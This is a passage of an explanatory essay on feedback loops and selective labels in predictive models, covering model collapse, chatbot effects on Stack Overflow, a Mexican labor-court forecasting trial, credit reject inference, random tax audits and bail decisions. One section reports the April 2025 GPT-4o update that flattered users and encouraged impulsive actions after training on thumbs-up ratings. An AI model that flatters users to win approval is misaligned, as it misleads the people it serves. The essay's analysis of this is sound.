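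As chatbots improve, they can answer more hard programming questions, so the public record can lose hard questions as well as easy ones. In the Priest-Klein model of litigation, by contrast, better forecasts don't change the number of trials right at the legal standard, so the closest cases keep reaching court.

A private chat leaves a record of the question and answer with the company that runs the chatbot, whereas a settled lawsuit produces no judgment for anyone to learn from. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that these chat records give the owners of leading models an advantage over competitors who depend on public data. But the records often lack a reliable label, because no other programmers vote on the answer or correct it, and the user may leave without saying whether the code worked.

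Programmers, unlike litigants, can check an answer by running the code. If it crashes, they know the answer was wrong and can ask again, perhaps in public. If it runs but contains a security flaw, they may never find out, just as litigants may never learn that a forecast both sides trusted was wrong. The questions people still post after trying a chatbot therefore probably reflect its obvious failures more than its subtle ones.

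Old answers remain online, so a model developer who keeps them in the training data still has plenty of easy questions about established programming languages. But those answers don't cover software released last month. KIberblick considers it an open question whether models can learn enough about new tools from documentation and code alone.

The loss of public questions is well established, but none of these studies tested whether it harms later models by training one on the reduced public record. Han and colleagues note that language models have become considerably better at complex problems over time.

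### When a model labels its successor's data

Some of the answers that people still post probably come from chatbots. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, followed Stack Overflow users who had mostly asked questions before ChatGPT's release. In the following year, these users asked fewer questions and posted more answers. Their answers grew more similar to the ones ChatGPT gave to the same questions, even though the site had banned AI-written posts within a week of the release. Askers accepted a smaller share of these users' answers than before.

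Estimates for the wider web are less certain. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites an estimate that AI text became about four times as common in top search results between 2023 and 2025. It also cites a projection of up to 74% for the share of new web pages with at least some AI-generated or AI-edited content.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how much bias can build up when a model's output becomes training data. In their main example, some people tag their own photos and others let a model do it, and the developer later collects all the photos and retrains. Each round adds m examples with human labels and k with the model's labels. If each model is at most δ more biased than the data it learned from, its bias never exceeds

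(m + k)/m × δ,

no matter how many rounds there are.

The limit comes from a balance between the two kinds of data. Suppose the collected data have a bias of b, and the next model has a bias of b + δ. That model labels a share k/(m + k) of the new examples, and people label the rest without bias. The data stop getting worse when b equals (b + δ) × k/(m + k), which happens at b = kδ/m. Adding the model's extra δ gives the formula. If δ is 2 percentage points and people label a fifth of the new examples, the limit is 10 points. If they label half, it is 4. The human labels limit the bias in both cases but don't bring it back towards zero.

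The size of δ depends on how the model chooses its output. Taori and Hashimoto describe visually indistinguishable photos of female healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors. A model that always gives the most likely label labels everyone a nurse and is right 67% of the time. A model that labels a random two thirds as nurses keeps the proportions correct but is right only 56% of the time. If the first model labels 80% of the new photos, only about 7% of the new labels are "doctor" instead of 33%, so the more accurate model distorts the data more.

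Their experiments show the same contrast. The results below are for runs in which the model labelled or wrote 80% of the new data.

| Task | Bias measured | First model | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling images, half of them of dogs | Share labelled "dog" | About 50% | 0.8 points higher |
| Labelling people in activities where 70% were women | Share labelled female | 90% | 97% |
| Completing sentences by random sampling | Quotation marks per text | 0.4 | 0.6 |
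| Completing sentences by searching for the likeliest text | Quotation marks per text | 2.5 | 5.7 |

The dog labeller's overall accuracy rose even as its bias grew, because each round gave it more data. A developer who checked only accuracy would have seen only improvement. In the last row, the bias exceeded the predicted limit. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated δ from the first model alone, and later models could have added more than that.

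### Model collapse and the fate of old data

When a chatbot writes whole web pages, it can supply both the examples and the labels that later models are trained on. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed that when each model in a chain is trained on the previous one's output, the models first lose rare cases and later most of their variety. They call this model collapse.

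*RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the cause with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a 2, and then reweights the die to match those ten rolls. The new die can't produce a 2, and neither can any later die made the same way. Ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one number about 73% of the time, and after enough rounds of rolling and reweighting, only one number is left.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this by training a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then training each later generation only on text written by the previous one. Predictions got worse, with perplexity (roughly the number of words a model is choosing between) rising from 20 to 28. The decline was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles. Some of the decline may come from how the models generated text. They searched for likely continuations, the method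 that amplified repetition most in Taori and Hashimoto's experiment.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text on the web doesn't delete the old text. They trained chains of small language models on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous data, the error on real test stories rose with every generation. Using larger amounts of purely synthetic text slowed this rise but didn't stop it. When the new stories were added to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. But for a model that generated faces, the error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and the model stopped producing details such as glasses.

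They also proved, for linear models, that accumulation keeps the error below a fixed limit. The arithmetic is the same for a model that only estimates an average. Each model produces a new batch of data around its estimate, with some random error. If the batch replaces the old data, the next estimate takes on the whole error. If it joins the old data, the i-th batch is only 1/i of the total, so it moves the estimate by 1/i of its error and adds 1/i² to the expected squared error. These additions sum to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never goes above 1.65.

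| Models in the chain | Replace old data | Replace it with ever larger synthetic sets | Add to old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The entries are expected squared errors, as multiples of the first model's error.

Shumailov and colleagues' findings are therefore consistent with those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues on what happens when old data disappear. The two groups differ over whether the web resembles that case or one in which data accumulate. Accumulation is closer for most text, although a developer who wants recent facts, or who trains on a fixed amount of data, can't give every old page the same weight forever.

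The proof also depends on errors being random, so that they partly cancel, which doesn't happen with a bias that pushes every model in the same direction. If the original human data stay in the collection but nobody adds any more, Taori and Hashimoto's round-by-round formula allows a bias of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) × δ. That is 2.9δ for the tenth model and 5.2δ for the hundredth, and it has no upper limit. Keeping old data protects against the accidental loss of rare cases, but a systematic bias stays bounded only if people keep adding new human-written examples. The missing Stack Overflow questions could therefore matter, because they reduce m while chatbot text increases k.

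### Later work on collapse

Research since 2025 has mostly narrowed the claims on both sides. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models, but that some models collapse severely even when all the old data are kept. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) discusses an intermediate case in which all the data accumulate but each model trains on only a sample of them. In experiments, the error seems to level off, though nobody had proved that it must.

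*Context Collapse* (2026) points out that variety can start to shrink before average performance suffers, so an overall score may miss the loss. Rare cases matter most in fields such as medicine. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) tested medical text over five generations, using an old model with 124 million parameters and a newer one with 8 billion. Each generation of the newer model restarted from its original weights and trained only on records that the previous generation had written. This separates the effect of bad data from any gradual damage to the model itself, but the design again discards old data.

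This kind of loop can form without retraining. Many chatbots search for documents before they answer, and *RAG Collapse* reports that answers lose variety when the model wrote those documents itself. A chatbot could therefore be affected as soon as its text appears in search results.

Developers can try to keep a model's old output out of its successor's training data. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers began to watermark machine translations because they worried about training on them. Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, study a setting where an adversary inserts a model's past output into its training data. They find theoretical support for cleaning data, watermarking and filtering output, but also conditions under which these methods fail. Filtering is harder when the text comes from someone else's model, and *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*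 notes that earlier theories considered a single chain of models, whereas thousands of real models draw on the same pool of text.

Unlike the Stack Overflow studies, the experiments show an effect on later models. But the researchers chose how much synthetic text to use and what to do with the old data, so the experiments don't show that AI text already on the web has made a widely used chatbot worse.

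### Ratings and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a change in training data visibly affected ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI gave its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

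OpenAI's tests before launch didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks used in training, so it was poorly suited to exposing a fault in them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and launched the model anyway.

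| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | Finished the release and started monitoring it |
| Sunday 27 | Changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

Users choose whether to click the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people see a flattering answer and half of them like it. If 6% of those who like it and 3% of the others rate it, the company gets 30 thumbs up and 15 thumbs down, an approval rate of 67% instead of 50%. OpenAI hasn't published figures on who rates answers, so nobody outside the company can tell whether this difference contributed. The company could find out by asking a random sample of users for ratings and comparing them with the voluntary ones.

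A rating from every user wouldn't fully solve the problem, because many people may sincerely prefer an agreeable answer that serves them badly. In its earlier statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight. That would change what the label measures, which sampling users at random would not do.

This is the clearest case of user feedback changing a deployed language model, though it is weaker evidence of what caused the change. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and said the new signal had "likely" amplified the shift. It didn't publish a comparison of the same update with and without the ratings. OpenAI also withdrew this single update within days, so the episode doesn't show what would have happened if users had kept rating the flattering model and OpenAI had trained the next one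 on those ratings.

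## Randomised experiments: giving litigants a forecast

OpenAI published no comparison of the same update with and without the new ratings. Three economists ran that kind of comparison in a court by giving a forecast to some litigants and not to others. Such trials are rare; one review found only 50 randomised studies in the American legal system between 1963 and 2015, most of them about mediation and other alternatives to trial.

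Sadka, Seira and Woodruff worked with the Mexico City Labor Court for *Information and Bargaining through Agents* (2018). Over 95% of the court's cases come from dismissed workers who say their employer never paid them severance, which is normally at least 90 days' wages. The court received more than 35,000 cases a year and finished fewer than 30,000. About 55% of its cases settled, compared with about 80% of similar disputes in the United States. Waiting for a judgment was risky even for workers with good claims, because more than half of those who won collected nothing from their employers.

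### A calculator trained on closed cases

The researchers built a forecasting model called the calculator. They trained the first version on 2,158 closed cases from one of the court's 20 subcourts, and the second on 5,005 closed cases from five subcourts. The calculator used facts from the worker's initial claim, such as wage, length of service and type of lawyer, to estimate the chance of each possible ending and how much the worker would collect.

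In one sample sheet, the worker was legally entitled to at least 44,110 pesos for unfair dismissal. The calculator gave a 65% chance of a settlement worth about 26,000 pesos and a 3% chance of a judgment that paid about 51,000. Every other outcome paid nothing, so the expected payment was 18,699 pesos, less than half the legal minimum.

The training data were already a selected sample. About 30% of the cases filed in 2011 were still open at the end of 2015, and most of those would end in a judgment or be dropped. Judgments made up 9% of the 5,005 closed cases, but Sadka and colleagues estimate that about 25% of all cases eventually reach one. The first version had only 55 judgments to learn from, so they added 241 older ones.

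They compared 956 open cases with the closed ones, found that the recorded facts were very similar, and warned the litigants about the possible bias. However, none of the open cases had settled, and that difference matters here. Forecasts of settlement amounts were probably less affected, because nearly all settlements came within two years of filing.

### Who received a forecast

| Phase | Participants | Cases | Assigned a forecast | Unit of randomisation |
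|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from March 2016 | Cases at any stage, in one subcourt | 636 | 315 | Case |
| 2, from October 2016 | First hearings, in five subcourts | 1,096 | 768 | Day |
| 3, from May 2017 | Dismissed workers who had not yet hired a lawyer | 1,929 | 925 | Day |

In phase 1, both sides received the same sheet, and an interviewer spent about five minutes explaining it. In phase 2, both sides saw the expected settlement and a warning about their own risk in court. Workers saw how often people collected nothing after a judgment, and employers saw the average amount collected by workers who won. These warnings should resolve a disagreement faster than a neutral forecast would, because they give each side a reason to be less optimistic. In phase 3, only the worker received the forecast.

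### Settlements rose when the worker was in the room

In phase 1, 6% of cases without a forecast settled on the day of the hearing, compared with 11% of cases with one. In phase 2, the rates were about 16% and 20%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance even at the 10% level. The working paper's summary describes the overall effect as a doubling, while *Information and bargaining through agents* (Sadka et al., 2024), the published version, reports that the forecasts nearly doubled settlement rates.

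Almost all of the effect came from the 18% of hearings that the worker attended. These figures combine the first two phases and come from the working paper's 2020 revision.

| | Same day, no forecast | Same day, forecast | Within about 42 months, no forecast | Within about 42 months, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker present | 23% | 38% | 50% | 58% |
| Worker absent | 11% | 13% | 44% | 42% |

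If the forecasts had only sped up settlements that would have happened anyway, the gap for workers who attended would have closed over time. In CSAE's *Bargaining through Agents Podcast Transcript* (2025), an interview by an Oxford research centre, Enrique Seira says that the effect stayed constant for four years. But the point estimate shrank from 15 points to 9, and by then it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16). The data are compatible with either a fully lasting effect or one that partly faded.

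Workers may turn up when a deal is already close, which would make attendance look more important than it is. But the court assigned hearing times at random, and workers were more likely to attend the earliest and latest ones. When the researchers used hearing times to adjust for who attended, their estimate of how much more effect the forecast had with the worker present stayed about the same.

The researchers also tested whether attention from research staff alone could cause settlements. A leaflet saying that the court offered free conciliators, who help the two sides negotiate, had no effect. But asking the two sides to sit down with a conciliator raised same-day settlement by about five percentage points in phase 1, as much as the forecast did, according to *Impact of Customized Information and Mediation on Labor Court Settlement Rates*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. Conciliation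 can therefore reduce the number of judgments on a court's record even when no one uses a predictive model.

### Overconfident workers and their lawyers

Before seeing any forecast in phase 1, workers put their chance of winning at 79% on average, and employers' lawyers put their own side's chance at 68%. The Priest-Klein condition for trial compares the two sides' estimates of the worker's chance, which here were 79% and 32%, a gap of 47 points. The calculator's average forecast for the same cases was 41%.

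Beliefs moved only part of the way toward the forecasts. In phase 3, workers' estimates started at 89% and fell by about six points after they saw the sheet. If the typical forecast was again about 41%, workers gave it a weight of about one eighth. A change that small would be enough to settle only the cases that were already close to settling, which fits the modest overall rise in settlements.

Most workers were using the court for the first time. Only 27% knew that the law entitled them to 90 days' wages, and between 20% and 50% gave wrong answers to each question about their own lawsuit. Private lawyers charged about 2,000 pesos ($100) to file a case and usually took 30% of what the worker collected. They claimed 86% more than public lawyers in comparable cases but recovered no more.

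A typical lawyer had more than 30 cases at once and could tolerate losing most of them while waiting for a large award, whereas a dismissed worker had one case and needed money soon. Sadka and colleagues argue that private lawyers therefore had little reason to pass on a discouraging forecast. Consistent with this, the effect appeared only among workers with private lawyers, but just 132 cases involved public lawyers, too few to rule out an effect among their clients.

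Some lawyers may have ignored the forecast simply because they didn't believe it. In phase 1, workers' lawyers were as overconfident as the workers themselves. Either way, models of settlement that treat each side as one person leave out the possibility that a forecast reaches the plaintiff's side but changes nothing, because the person who hears it isn't the one who would want to settle.

### Which cases left the record

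By 2020, nearly 90% of the cases in the first two phases had ended.

| Outcome | Without a forecast | With a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 41.3% | 47.8% |
| Judgment for the worker | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| Judgment for the employer | 26.9% | 19.6% |
| Dropped or expired | 13.6% | 13.7% |
| Still open | 11.9% | 13.1% |

If the results are taken at face value, the forecasts prevented about eight judgments per 100 cases, and workers would have lost nearly all of them. The extra settlements came mainly from cases where the calculator predicted a modest payment. Workers won 23% of the remaining judgments, compared with 19% in the group without forecasts, but there were fewer than 500 judgments in total, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

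The table probably overstates the effect, because cases at their first hearing settle more readily, and they made up 71% of the group with forecasts but 51% of the other group. This imbalance arose because phase 2 assigned forecasts to more than half of its cases. The estimates that adjust for subcourt show a rise of about nine points where the worker attended and a fall of two points elsewhere. Weighted by attendance, these average out to roughly zero. The trial is good evidence that a forecast changes which cases reach judgment when the worker receives it, but much weaker evidence that it changed the court's record as a whole.

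In Phase 3, forecasts led some workers to settle at an earlier stage, before suing. Within two months, 45% of workers with a forecast had settled without suing, compared with 39% of those without one. These disputes never become court files, so a developer training a model on filings would lack even the worker's wage and length of service.

Mexico has since made this kind of filter compulsory. J-PAL's *Information and mediation to improve labor courts* describes how the research informed a 2019 law that requires workers to meet a conciliator before suing over severance. Lawsuits now come from disputes that conciliation failed to resolve, but a calculator trained on cases from 2011 learned from cases that had not passed through this filter. Joyce Sadka told CSAE that she hopes new electronic records will make future calculators more accurate. The records could do so only if developers combine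 the courts' files with those of the conciliation centres.

### What a second calculator would learn

Nobody has reported retraining the calculator on the cases that followed. Unlike a model trained only on judgments, it treats settlement as a possible outcome and learns the amount, so settled cases stay in its data. The data don't include the decision a judge would have made in those cases.

Retraining could therefore affect two of the calculator's forecasts differently. Suppose the forecasts mainly led workers to settle cases they would have lost, which kept those judgments out of the record. A calculator retrained on the remaining judgments would give workers better odds of winning in court, so fewer would settle and courts would decide more weak claims, adding those judgments to the record. This error would tend to limit itself, as with the festival forecast that kept crowds away.

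Settlement amounts could instead reinforce the calculator's errors. If litigants settle for the predicted sum because the calculator predicted it, a sum that is too low becomes a training label for the next calculator. In this trial, the forecast drew settlements only weakly towards the predicted sum. About 29% of settlements in the forecast group were within 25% of the calculator's prediction, compared with 24% in the other group.

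For a direct test, researchers would train one calculator on cases that had a forecast and another on an equal number that had none, then score both on further cases without forecasts. They might be able to run a small version with the replication data from Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2023). But the first two phases produced only about 270 judgments with forecasts and 210 without, so the test would detect only a large loss of accuracy.

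Testing the forecasts for settled cases would take more work, such as asking retired judges to decide a random sample of settled files. To find out whether errors compound, the court would have to give some subcourts a calculator that developers keep retraining, some the original calculator and some none. Even among cases that had closed by the end of 2015, those that ended in judgment took 2.4 years on average, so two rounds of retraining would take about five years.

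### Two experiments outside the courts

The Mexican trial didn't reliably measure how both sides' beliefs changed after they saw the same forecast. A 2025 experiment by Benjamin Chen and Anthony Niblett, on forecasts and diverging beliefs, is relevant to this question. Evidence that a shared forecast brings the two sides' beliefs closer together would support the assumption behind the shared-forecast argument.

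Litigants whose beliefs move closer together may still not settle. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Algorithm*, a talk that Chen moderated, Niblett (2025) described research on how algorithmic predictions change settlements. The published abstract includes the research question but no findings. Niblett co-founded Blue J, which sells AI tools to tax and legal professionals.

The other experiment came close to testing retraining. Hakimov et al. (2026), in *Online Dispute Resolution*, registered a study in which pairs of strangers divide 100 points, worth £2 in total. Each person has a private fallback, a random number of points that they receive if the two don't agree. In one version, both submit a request, and the platform proposes a split if the requests add up to 100 or less. In another, the platform also proposes a split when the requests add up to more than 100. It estimates each person's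 fallback from their request and equally divides the points left over after subtracting both estimates.

Suppose two people ask for 60 and 55 of 100 points. If the algorithm estimates their fallbacks at 40 and 35, it splits the remaining 25 points equally and proposes 52.5 and 47.5. If it estimates 55 and 50, the fallbacks total more than 100, so it recommends no deal.

The researchers planned to fit the algorithm to requests from the version without it. They also planned to retrain it on requests made with the algorithm in place, citing the "selected labels problem". People might ask for more once an algorithm could get them out of an impasse, and the old relationship between requests and fallbacks would then no longer hold. In July 2026 they dropped the retraining, because requests in the two versions did not differ significantly and retraining would probably have produced much the same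 algorithm. They replaced it with a version that makes a correction 50% larger. In the second example, this would lower the estimates to 52.5 and 47.5, just low enough for a deal.

Their reasoning follows the theory of performative prediction, which holds that if people don't respond to a model, there is nothing for retraining to change. But a difference may exist even if it isn't statistically significant. The design could reliably detect shifts of about 0.12 to 0.15 standard deviations, but it might have missed smaller ones. Participants also played only four rounds, too few to develop the habits that lawyers might form by using a platform every week.

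The experiment also has none of the missing outcomes that "selective labels" usually refers to. The software assigned every fallback, so the researchers know them all, even for people who reached a deal. A real platform would not learn what users who reached a deal would have received without one. The registry doesn't yet list any results.

### Other courts and stronger forecasters

The Mexican workers knew very little about the law and their own claims, so they had more to learn from a forecast than most litigants would. Two companies with experienced lawyers would probably disagree less to begin with, so a forecast would have less to correct. Wider use of forecasts could also change who sues. Sadka and colleagues note that if forecasts sped up the court, more dismissed workers might sue, which would offset part of the fall in the backlog.

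The calculator was also simple and used a short list of facts from the first filing. Lera and colleagues' model also draws on later filings, and its AUC for plaintiff wins was 0.81. But settlement depends on whether people believe a forecast, so a more accurate model would remove more cases from the record only if people trusted it more than they trusted the calculator, or if it reached more of the people who would act on it.

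Whether the forecast reaches the worker may matter more, since the calculator had no measurable effect in the 82% of hearings that workers missed. A worker who asked a chatbot about the case at home wouldn't depend on a lawyer to pass the answer on, though no one has tested whether this would lead to as many settlements as a five-minute explanation in court. The effect could be smaller than in the trial if lawyers have to buy the forecasts. In Gans's model, two sides that start with different beliefs have a reason to pay for a prediction. In Mexico City, private lawyers would often make that choice, and they had the least to gain from a client who wanted to settle.

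## Letting some rejected cases through: does the new data correct the model?

Lenders, tax offices and employers, unlike courts, can accept some cases that their models would reject and see how those cases turn out. In theory, this exploration should correct a model's false rejections. Real examples are rare because accepting bad cases costs money and can hurt people.

### Loans granted without a credit score

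Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, granted 1,967 of them without scoring the applicants. About 66% of these borrowers fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 borrowers Monedo's model had approved.

Monedo usually approved between 20% and 40% of applicants. If the unscored borrowers were typical of everyone who applied, between 73% and 84% of refused applicants would have fallen behind on payments. Most of the model's refusals would then have been correct, but roughly one in five refused applicants would have repaid.

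Most lenders have no such sample. Some use reject inference instead: they guess whether refused applicants would have repaid and add the guesses to the training data. The crudest method records every refused applicant as a default. In "hard cutoff" labelling, the lender labels each one good or bad depending on whether their score from the existing model is above or below a cutoff. In "parceling", the lender groups them into score bands and randomly labels some in each band as defaults, usually at a higher rate than among approved borrowers with similar scores.

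*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods with a more cautious one that builds on *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019). The cautious method sets aside the refused applicants who differ most from approved borrowers, because guesses about them are unreliable, and those who differ least, because they add little information. A simple model then labels only the applicants whose outcomes it predicts with the most confidence, and a more powerful model trains on the enlarged data. The researchers tested every method on the unscored loans.

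| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Bad loans among the applicants ranked safest |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Record them all as defaults | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Hard cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweight approved borrowers | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Label only selected applicants | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The last column is an average over approval rates from 20% to 40%. Even the best method prevented fewer than two bad loans in every 100. Kozodoi and colleagues value its advantage at $2.97 per loan, which by their formula is the gain over reweighting. The gain over ignoring refused applicants would be about $3.90 per loan.

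Reject inference made a bigger difference to testing. When the researchers tested a model only on approved borrowers, their estimate of its AUC was typically off by 0.12. They reduced this error to 0.01 by including refused applicants and drawing their outcomes at random, using an older model's predicted chances of default. An applicant with a 70% chance of default was recorded as defaulting in 70% of the draws, and the researchers averaged the results. They estimate that a lender who used this test to choose its approval rate would earn $29.27 more per loan. That looks too high, because they also say the gain is at most 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on their average loan of $375.

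The random draws rely on the old model's forecasts, so they can also repeat its mistakes. In the example of groups A and B, drawing group B's outcomes from the bank's 60% forecast would seem to confirm that forecast, even though the true repayment rate was 80%. Monedo could check the method only because it had the unscored loans.

The main comparison used those loans only for testing. In a smaller analysis, Kozodoi and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on them. It beat one trained on approved borrowers on all four performance measures, although there were about 20 times as many approved borrowers. This is good evidence that a small random sample contains information that a large filtered one lacks. But part of the advantage may come from training and testing on loans from the same sample.

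They also simulated 500 rounds of lending and retraining. The model trained only on approved borrowers' outcomes slowly improved as its data grew, but on average about six more of every 100 loans it approved went bad than with a model trained on all applicants' outcomes. Labelling selected refused applicants closed about a quarter of that gap.

### How many random approvals a lender needs

Suppose a bank's model predicts that group B will repay 60% of the time, and the bank approves a random 1% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. The number of loans it needs to detect an error depends on the forecast p₀ and the true rate p₁:

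n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

This gives the bank an 80% chance of noticing the error with a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time.

| True repayment rate | Error in the forecast | Random loans needed | Rejections needed if 1% get a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 points | 42 | 4,200 |
| 70% | 10 points | 180 | 18,000 |
| 65% | 5 points | 740 | 74,000 |

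A 20-point error is therefore easy for a large lender to find. The bank in the earlier example, with 1,000 applicants a year from group B, would make only ten random loans a year to them, so it would need more than four years to find the error. By then the repayment rate might have changed. If the bank approved 5% of these applicants at random, it would have enough loans within a year.

These figures assume that the bank checks the right group. If the error affects only a tenth of rejected applicants, the bank needs 42,000 rejections to make 42 random loans to affected people. Monedo's 1,967 loans would be enough to find a 20-point error of this kind in any group that made up at least about 2% of its applicants.

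Finding the error doesn't automatically correct the model. Suppose the bank approves 8,000 applicants on their scores and rejects 4,200, then gives loans to 42 of the rejected applicants, chosen at random. If it adds these 42 loans to its records without weighting them, they make up about 0.5% of the training data, and a model that shares information between groups may hardly change. For the 42 loans to represent all the rejected applicants, the bank has to count each one 100 times, which raises their share to about a third. A model with a separate estimate for group B would not need this weighting, because the random loans would be its only evidence about that group.

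The bank can also vary the chance of approval. With the 70% cutoff and the profits in the earlier example, a loan to someone with a 65% chance of repaying loses $50 on average, while a loan to someone with a 30% chance loses $400. The bank could approve 5% of applicants just below the cutoff and 0.5% of those far below it, then weight their loans by 20 and 200 respectively. This costs less, but if a group with a 30% forecast would repay 80% of the time, the bank would take longer to discover it.

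### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service has explored in this way for years. It audits about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year, nearly line by line, to estimate how much tax people fail to report. It also trains a scoring system on these audits and uses the scores to choose returns for its ordinary audits. It doesn't add the results of the ordinary audits to the training data, so the scoring system is never trained on a sample it selected itself.

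The drawback of random audits is that most find little. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether the IRS could get both revenue and a reliable estimate from the same audits. They used the results of random audits from 2006 to 2014, so they knew the outcome for every return. Each year, their simulated agency chose 600 returns out of more than 10,000, learned the results after a delay and retrained its model. It chose entirely at random for the first two years.

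One of their methods groups returns by predicted underpayment and audits more from the groups with high predictions, but gives every return some chance of being audited. Reweighting the results therefore works here, although it didn't work for the bank with a fixed cutoff.

| Choice of audits | Unreported tax found | Bias in the estimate of average underpayment | Typical error in that estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
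|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 15% | 53% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 19% | 37% |
| Highest predictions, with a tenth random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 10% | 38% |
| Weighted groups | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31% | 38% |

The typical error combines the bias with the variation between repeated runs. Making a tenth of the audits random cut the bias by more than half. It also reduced revenue by about 5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

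Retraining only on the returns with the highest predictions didn't reduce revenue, at least over these nine years. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the model's errors led it to select many ordinary returns for audit, which provided some accidental exploration. The model also started with two years of random audits. They warn that this might not be enough in a larger population. The model's estimate for all taxpayers was still badly biased, and an agency that tracked only revenue would have missed this bias.

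The weighted groups almost removed the bias, but a single year's estimate was typically off by nearly a third. Henderson and colleagues argue that a public agency needs an unbiased method even if its estimates vary more. Their argument makes more sense at the scale of the real programme, where 15,000 audits instead of 600 would reduce the variation to about a fifth of its size, or 6%. More audits of the same high-risk returns wouldn't necessarily reduce the bias.

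### Strict and lenient judges

Releasing defendants at random would be much harder to justify than auditing tax returns at random, but some courts already assign cases to judges almost at random, and some judges release more people than others. A defendant whom one judge would jail may therefore get bail from another, which lets researchers see how that defendant behaves after release.

Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each handle 1,000 similar cases. The strict judge releases 700 defendants, of whom 70 miss a hearing. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 150 miss one. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, plus 200 others, then 80 of those 200 miss a hearing. That is 40%, compared with 10% for the defendants both judges would release.

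*The Selective Labels Problem* uses this variation to test an algorithm with a method called contraction. The method starts with the 900 defendants the lenient judge released and removes the 200 the algorithm rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed. This leaves 700, the same number the strict judge released. If 50 of them missed a hearing, the algorithm did better than the strict judge, whose releases led to 70 missed hearings. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) also compares an algorithm with judges' bail decisions, and it too lacks outcomes for jailed defendants.

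Nobody learns what the 100 defendants jailed by the lenient judge would have done, so the total number of missed hearings if everyone were released could be anywhere from 150 to 250. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that comparing judges reveals nothing about the kinds of defendants that every judge consistently jails. Those are also the defendants on whom a developer's model has no data.

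The 40% figure depends on the lenient judge releasing everyone the strict judge would. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) shows how this assumption can fail, using an example of judges who decide whether people were negligent. Of 1,000 people, one judge finds 590 liable and another finds 510. The first finds 80 more people liable because she catches 240 more of the negligent people and wrongly blames 160 fewer of the careful ones. A researcher who attributed the difference of 80 to strictness in borderline cases would miss that the first judge is more accurate. In the bail example, the lenient judge might likewise be better at recognising risk and jail some people whom the strict judge releases.

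When a judge overrules an algorithm and releases someone it would have jailed, the data also gains an outcome that it would otherwise lack. But these releases are a poor substitute for random ones, because the judge may have seen something that isn't in the data. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

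### Randomising the advice

A court can also run an experiment without randomising who goes free, by giving judges an algorithm's advice in a random half of cases and leaving every decision to them. In 2025, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues published a method for analysing such trials and applied it to a real criminal justice case. D'Amour (2025) explains the method in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

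The method relies on a cancellation. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each half, and the same unknown number in each half, T, would commit a new offence if released.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 800 | 820 |
| Released and offended | 120 | 115 |
| Jailed | 200 | 180 |
| Jailed but would have offended | T − 120 | T − 115 |
| Jailed but would not have offended | 320 − T | 295 − T |

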